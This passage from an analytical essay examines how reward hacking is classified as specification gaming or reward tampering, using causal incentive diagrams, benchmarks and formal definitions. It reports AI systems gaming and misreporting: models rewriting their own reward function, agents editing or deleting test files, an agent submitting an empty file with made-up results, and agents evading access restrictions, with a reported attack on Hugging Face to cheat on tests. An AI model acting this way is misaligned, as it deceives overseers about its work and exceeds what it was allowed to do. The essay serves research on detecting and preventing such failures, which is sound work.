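One remedy, giving the primary signal more weight, would rewrite the scoring rule, which implies gaming. Another, asking users a better question than thumbs up or down, would improve the measurement, which implies tampering. OpenAI reports that changing the standing instructions mitigated much of the harm, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists new instructions among the company's further plans, along with refined training techniques and more guardrails. Instructions are part of neither the scoring rule nor the measurement. Restoring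 the old version stopped the behaviour, but it undid every change at once, so it doesn't show which change was at fault.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tested the new model on a small number of users, and the results were good on their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. A causal model that extends as far as the release will therefore include users' opinions twice, once as a source of reward and once as a check on the result.

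### Where the verdicts differ

The table gives the starting point of the reward process and the resulting label in each case. "Gaming" is short for specification gaming.

| Case | Designer's intended model | What the agent can influence | What the learned goal refers to | Which remedy works | Modeller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Score counter: gaming | Score counter: gaming | Unknown start: gaming | Score counter: gaming | Gaming, unless the targets count as sensors |
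| Robot hand | Camera's view: input tampering | Camera: gaming | Unknown start: gaming | Camera's view: input tampering, though a new reward might also work | Either |
| Mythos Preview's timed code | Split between timed and untimed code: input tampering | Clock: gaming | Unknown start: gaming or misgeneralization | Depends on how one describes the repair | Either |
| GPT-4o update | Unsettled, because user approval was both an aim and a measure | Past user ratings: gaming | Unknown start: gaming | Weighting of the signals: gaming, though better ratings might also work | Either |

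The influence and learned-goal columns agree in almost every case, but this is weak evidence that "gaming" is the right label. On the influence view, the label is "gaming" because none of these systems changed anything that was off limits to it. On the learned-goal view, an agent that works directly towards whatever it pursues never counts as tampering, so almost any exploit that training had rewarded would get the same label.

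Of the first four principles, only the intended-model view lets us separate the boat from the robot hand without first looking for a repair, and only it gives no answer for GPT-4o. Both results follow from its reliance on what the designers intended. The researchers plainly wanted a real grasp and used the picture as evidence of it, while OpenAI wanted satisfied users and also used their satisfaction as evidence of something else.

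### Whether models make the same distinction

A trained model could treat gaming and tampering as different kinds of act even if people disagree about where the boundary lies. If it did, we would not expect rewarding it for gaming to make it tamper.

Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a curriculum of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models had never been trained to do this, but they did it in under 1% of attempts. Neither retraining them not to game the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

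*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies, including this experiment. Three of its authors scored each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. The 2024 study received the middle score, "proceed with caution", on all three. The main criticism is that its curriculum was artificial and ordinary training may never present a model with such a sequence. Uuk and colleagues interpret the low rate of tampering as a sign that this kind of generalization is rare, not that the models were incapable of tampering. They rate the overall evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", their term for supporting evidence with serious limitations.

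I think the experiment counts against a sharp difference in kind, since the models went from one to the other without being taught to. The low rate is harder to interpret, because the models may have been reluctant to change the reward function or may seldom have noticed that they could.

In later experiments, exploits generalized in other directions too. Thaman reports that Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on many low-stakes reward hacks, and that the models went on to find new hacks and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed the wider misbehaviour after training in coding environments, which are less contrived than a curriculum of gameable tasks. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the models that had learned to edit test files also deferred to the grader about Python style.

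Agents also combine different kinds of exploit in a single run. Thaman's benchmark records every category that a run triggers and picks the main one by a fixed order of priority. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model in five steps. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file along with made-up results. It did not modify the checker, and it gave limited time as its reason for the shortcut.

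Rogero describes an escalation in 2026. Agents that could not find leaked answers on the web looked for a test's source code on GitHub, and when developers restricted GitHub, they looked for ways around the restriction or for copies elsewhere. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. These steps become more serious, but their seriousness doesn't determine whether they count as gaming or tampering. Editing one line in a local test file alters the scoring machinery, but breaking into a company to read an answer key may not.

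Thaman's results provide some evidence on the other side. Rogero takes them to show that different models hack in qualitatively different ways, so how readily a model uses one kind of exploit may not predict how readily it uses another. But the models may also have differed in which exploits they could find.

Models may be more sensitive to whether hacking is permitted than to the reward boundary. That would fit the success of MacDiarmid and colleagues' prompt, which presented hacking as acceptable. Rogero cautions that researchers poorly understand why such prompts work and have found gaps in them. A more direct test would train one model only on exploits that leave the grader unchanged and another only on edits to the grader, with permission held constant, and then give each model the chance to do both.

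## Whether a boundary chosen by the modeller is enough for alignment work

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o without deciding whether the flattery was gaming or tampering, and a clearer label would probably not have helped. In other situations, people use the label to choose a repair, to argue that a design gives an agent no reason to tamper, to count failures, and to tell outsiders what went wrong. The modeller's freedom to place the reward boundary matters much more for some of these uses than for others.

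### Choosing a repair

An engineer who draws an unhelpful boundary while looking for a repair usually finds out, because the repair doesn't work. When Thaman tested four protections against exploits, for example, each helped on its own and all four together helped most. The results would have been the same if Thaman had sorted the exploits differently, or not at all.

A modeller can still do harm by leaving out a variable. A team whose diagram has no test file is unlikely to think of locking it. But that is a mistake about which variables to include, and a team that includes the file can see that locking it would help, wherever it draws the boundary.

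### A recommender with one diagram and two answers

A proof that a design gives no incentive to tamper has no such safeguard, because a company may rely on the proof before anyone has seen the system misbehave. Two examples in *Discovering Agents* provide the strongest evidence that modelling choices can make these proofs unsafe.

One example is the recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which earns reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones so that it has no incentive to change its users' opinions. The diagram has five variables: the user's initial opinion, a model of that opinion, the posts, the user's later opinion, and the predicted clicks, which are the utility. The posts affect both the later opinion and the predicted clicks. The predicted clicks also depend on the model of the initial opinion, but not on the later opinion. No directed path therefore runs from the posts through the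 later opinion to the utility, so the graphical test finds no instrumental control incentive on that opinion. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the design was safe in this respect.

Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that this conclusion depends on where the click predictor came from. Engineers commonly train such a predictor on records of past users. In an invented example, past users clicked on 4 of the next 10 links after a calm post and 6 after an inflammatory post, which hardened their opinions. A predictor trained on these records forecasts 4 and 6 clicks, so the recommender learns to show inflammatory posts. If the users' opinions had not changed, they would have clicked on only 3 links after an inflammatory post, and the recommender would have learned to show calm posts. A different predictor might estimate the clicks of a user whose opinions never change. It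 would forecast 4 and 3 clicks whether or not real users' opinions change.

| How engineers made the predictor | What the recommender learns if posts shift opinions | What it learns if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| From records of past users | Show inflammatory posts | Show calm posts |
| By estimating clicks with opinions held fixed | Show calm posts | Show calm posts |

With the first predictor, the recommender adapts to the way its posts change people, which is how Kenton and colleagues detect goal-directed influence. An arrow runs from the mechanism variable for the later opinion to the one for the predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's policy. With the second predictor, there is no arrow from the opinion mechanism to the click mechanism. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had something like the second predictor in mind, but the original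 diagram fits both.

Two companies could publish causal models with the same variables, arrows and reward boundary, even though only one company's recommender is safe in the sense claimed.

### A critic, an actor and a missing incentive

The other example is the actor-critic system, where the modeller gives one node the wrong label. The critic's decision is Q, its list of predicted rewards for the possible actions. The actor's decision is an action A, which leads to a state S and then a reward R. The actor wants the action with the best prediction, so its utility is

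Y = Q(A)

The critic wants its prediction to match the reward, so its utility is

W = −(R − Y)²

Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 for going left and 0.9 for going right. The actor goes right, so Y is 0.9. If the reward turns out to be 0.7, W is −(0.7 − 0.9)² = −0.04, and the critic would do better by predicting 0.7 next time.

Because the actor only follows advice, a modeller might reasonably draw it as a chance node and treat the critic as the only agent. The diagram then contains these two chains:

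Q → Y → W

A → S → R → W

There is also an arrow from A to Y, but none from Q to A. The only directed path from the critic's decision to its utility is the first chain, which contains neither the state nor the reward. By the graphical test, the critic therefore has no incentive to influence either. Yet the actor and critic together do pursue reward, although the diagram shows neither part doing so. If the designers changed the environment so that going left gave a reward of 1, the critic would learn to predict 1 for left, and the actor would start going left. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with raising this problem in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

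Their procedure for finding agents corrects the mistake by labelling both the actor and the critic as agents. But instrumental control incentives are currently defined only for a single agent, so researchers would need a new definition to analyse the corrected diagram. A less detailed diagram that treats the whole system as one agent shows the incentives correctly, so more detail does not always make a diagram more reliable.

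### A condition for trusting the diagram

Kenton and colleagues propose that, for graphical incentive analysis to be relied on, only the mechanisms of decisions should have incoming arrows. Both faulty diagrams fail this condition. In the recommender, the mechanism for predicted clicks depends on how users' opinions change, but predicted clicks are not a decision. In the actor-critic system, the actor's mechanism depends on the critic's, but the diagram does not label the actor's choice as a decision. Labelling that choice as a decision fixes the actor-critic diagram. To fix the problem in the recommender, the engineers would have to build the predictor differently.

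Kenton and colleagues consider the condition reasonable in many cases, because causal modellers often assume that mechanisms are independent. For instance, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. But they warn that this assumption can fail when the data come from agents, and give sociological data and data from reinforcement learning agents in training as likely examples. Many reward processes include something learned from such data. If people start to rate answers differently, a company that retrains its reward model on their ratings will get a different reward model, so the mechanism for the reward has an incoming arrow. The condition therefore rules out a simple graphical proof for many of the systems where one would be most useful.

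A modeller could also satisfy the condition by deleting variables. If the recommender's diagram leaves out the users' later opinions, it contains no mechanism that could have an arrow to the predicted clicks. The smaller diagram supports no claim about opinions, since it doesn't include them, but a hurried reader might still find it reassuring.

When a person and a robot share the same utility, the procedure for finding agents assigns all their decisions to a single agent. That would be a serious error in a study of reward tampering, where it matters whether the user or the robot changed the reward function.

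To prove that a design is safe, a modeller needs both a coherent frame and evidence about how engineers made each part of the reward process and what would change if people or other systems behaved differently.

### Counting failures

Researchers who count failures need to know where one category ends and the next begins. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built detectors for six categories of reward hacking: specification gaming, reward tampering, proxy optimisation, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns and wireheading. They define reward tampering as direct manipulation of the reward signal or the mechanism that computes it, but they also list direct modification of the reward signal as an example of wireheading. They give a boat that circles for checkpoints as an example of specification gaming, but it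 would also fit proxy optimisation, which they define as optimising a measure that correlates poorly with the true objective.

The overlap matters less for Shihab and colleagues' total count. Among the 13,091 episodes that no expert had labelled, they counted an episode as reward hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. That rule works only if one episode can trigger several detectors. But the overlap makes the number of episodes in any one category a poor measure of how often that kind of failure occurs on its own.

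Later benchmarks have dealt with overlap in different ways. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) expanded the six categories to 54 kinds of coding exploit and allowed several labels per run. About 39% of its runs have more than one label, most often "test modification" together with "test case targeting", so the category shares can add up to more than 100%.

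Benchmarks that report a single main label need an order of priority. Thaman puts tampering first and tailoring a solution to visible checks last. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets, each with its own labels, into 92,761 rows. For runs with several labels in one of these datasets, it ranks sabotage above hardcoded solutions, and hardcoded solutions above bypassed constraints. If a run hardcoded its answers and also got around a restriction in order to edit a protected file, Thaman's main label would be tampering, while *RH-Detect* would probably use "evaluation gaming", its category for hardcoded solutions.

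RH-Detect also divides changes to the scoring machinery into narrow categories. Modifying a test is evaluation gaming, patching the test runner is "environment exploitation", and overwriting the grading function is reward tampering. When Quan and colleagues asked language models to tell hacked responses from clean ones, Qwen 3.5 Flash was right on 99.1% of 334 tampering examples but only 72.1% of 43 environment exploitation examples. A team that put both categories inside the reward process would report 96.0% for tampering from the same answers. The number of tampering examples also matches the number from one source, a set of arithmetic puzzles, so the gap may reflect a difference between datasets more than a difference between kinds of failure.

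Definitions differ even for behaviour that does not interfere with the scoring machinery. *RH-Detect* treats sycophancy as a category of reward hacking, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* treats it as specification gaming when it occurs in deployment.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows how much a count of reward hacking can depend on definitions. They gave coding agents problems along with test files the agents could edit. They counted hardcoded answers as reward hacking, as well as every change to the tests except deletion. Gemini sometimes deleted a test file after its program had passed, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to training that taught it to tidy up. They classified deletion as other misaligned behaviour, along with heuristic solutions, which pass some tests by a structured shortcut but don't solve the general problem.

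The table shows how the rates change on the 145 problems with unambiguous tests if someone draws the line elsewhere.

| What counts as reward hacking | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers and edited tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus deleted test files | 0.7% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| The same as the first row, plus heuristic solutions | 1.4% | 22.8% | 0.7% |
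| All of these | 1.4% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

Claude Code has the highest rate in the first row and Gemini in the second. Neither choice is odd, since Gomez counts any change to a test file as reward hacking. The numbers are small, and 0.7% is a single problem, but more data would not settle whether to count a deleted file.

Gabor and colleagues avoid most of the harm by publishing separate figures for each kind of act, so anyone who prefers a different boundary can recalculate the rates. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* instead places known opportunities to cheat in each environment, and a program then checks whether the agent used them. Different teams should therefore get the same count from the same runs, although the method is less suited to exploits nobody anticipated.

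### Comparing returns without a boundary

Researchers can avoid the boundary altogether if they compare what policies achieve and ignore how they achieve it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take this approach in the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, meaning its total reward with later rewards discounted. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

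J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A score is hackable if a change of policy can improve it while making the real result worse. In the coding example, π might write the honest program, with an observed reward of 0.6 and an intended reward of 0.6. The policy π′ writes a careless program that passes only three of the original tests, then rewrites the other seven. Its observed reward is 1.0 and its intended reward is 0.3, so the score is hackable. Both returns stay the same whether the test file belongs to the task or to the reward process, so the boundary doesn't affect the answer. This is also true of Jiang's boundary-invariant analysis.

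The definition doesn't settle the terminology, however. A workshop version, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), calls the same property "gameable" and distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering in a footnote. The definition also requires someone to supply the true reward, so the designer's intentions still matter, though only for judging results.

Comparing the agent in the running example with the honest policy also does not show that the score is hackable, even though the company would want to know that its agent had rewritten the tests. The agent keeps its honest program and rewrites the four tests it failed, for an observed reward of 1.0 and an intended reward of 0.6. This raises the score without making the program any worse, and the second inequality is strict, so it would hold only if the intended reward fell.

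The definition is very demanding in another respect. Suppose a program can fail, partly work or fully work, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. One policy's programs always partly work, so it averages 0.6 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. Another policy's programs fail half the time and fully work the other half, so it averages 0.5 on both. The first policy is therefore better on the true reward but worse on the proxy, which makes the proxy hackable even though it ranks the three outcomes correctly.

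Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. If an agent may use any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return. Useful unhackable proxies exist if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies and a technical condition holds, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

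Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Their definition is also symmetric, so it covers policies that score badly on the proxy but do great good, though they remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

Others have tried to make the comparison more practical. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the best-scoring coding agent has an intended reward of 0.3, the score is hackable relative to an older agent that achieved 0.5, but not relative to one that achieved 0.2. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition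 of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. By that standard, a coding agent with an intended reward of 0.3 may be disappointing but still better than no agent.

None of these comparisons can show which part of a system to repair. An agent could get an observed reward of 1.0 and an intended reward of 0.3 by rewriting the test file, replacing the grading code or memorising the answers to the ten tests. The company might respond by locking the file, moving the grader to another machine or adding hidden tests, but it can't tell from the two rewards which to choose.

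*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a more general result of this kind. Some agents plan with a world model, which predicts the consequences of their actions. If the world model is faulty, an agent can prefer the worse of two policies even though its reward function is correct. The paper shows that, in every such case, some faulty reward function would reverse the same preference in the real environment. Engineers who know only that the agent prefers the worse policy therefore can't tell whether the world model or the reward function is at fault.

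Returns can sometimes narrow the search for a fault, but engineers usually need a causal model to finish it. Suppose the reward depends only on the action, and one policy always takes the action that earns a reward of 1, while another never does and earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, their returns are 2 and 0 whatever happens in the environment. No error in the world model could make the second policy look better, so a preference for it would have to come from something else.

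### What a report needs to state

People outside a development team usually see the label without the causal model behind it, and the label can affect how serious they think a failure is. Shihab and colleagues rate the severity of specification gaming as "low to high" and reward tampering as "high to critical". An engineer who redrew the boundary to include the test file in the reward process could change the label for the same edit from specification gaming to reward tampering, and so raise its severity range. Quan and colleagues warn against treating their own categories as a severity scale.

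The choice of label also affects who seems to be at fault. "Specification gaming" sounds like the designer's mistake, and "reward tampering" sounds like misconduct by the agent. A company describing its own incident may have a reason to prefer one, depending on whether it is defending its engineers or its product. A broad label can obscure what kind of evidence it covers. Uuk and colleagues assess a study of specification gaming and an experiment on reward tampering under the single heading of reward hacking, and say that the specification gaming study gives an imprecise definition of the property it measures. A policymaker who reads only the overall rating can't tell how much of the evidence concerns agents that alter their own scoring.

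A defender of the modeller's choice can reply that these problems arise when modellers don't state their frames. If a report states its variables, boundary and intended conditions, readers can check the label and work out what it would be under a different boundary.

| What the report states | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Variables | Commands, program, test file, test report, score, logged number |
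| Boundary | The reward process begins at the test file |
| Intended conditions | The test runner reads the original ten tests |
| What the agent did | Wrote a program and rewrote four tests |
| Reward with and without the disputed act | 1.0 and 0.6 |
| How engineers made each part of the reward process | People wrote the tests and the grading code, and neither changes in response to users or agents |
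| Rule for acts that fit several labels | List every label that applies |

With this record, an engineer who thinks the reward process begins at the test report can relabel the edit as specification gaming. Someone who thinks the intended condition was "the tests check the written requirements" would also need the text of the four tests from before and after the edit. The record can't support every frame, because a reader may care about a variable that nobody logged, such as whether the agent had opened the grading code.

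Even a complete record does not determine which frame a safety claim should use. Suppose a company says openly that its reward process begins at the grader's score, and that its agent has no means of tampering because it can't reach the grader. Both statements are true in the company's frame, and any reader can verify them, but the agent can still rewrite the tests. The company has hidden nothing and applied the label correctly, so a critic has to argue that the frame is a bad one for this purpose, because customers want working software and will take the claim to mean that they can trust the test results.

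A stricter standard would accept a safety claim only if it holds under every boundary that a reasonable critic might draw. The coding company could meet this standard by protecting everything between the program and the logged number. A company whose chatbot learns from users' ratings could not, because a reasonable critic can count users' opinions as part of the reward process, and the chatbot cannot do its job without influencing those opinions.
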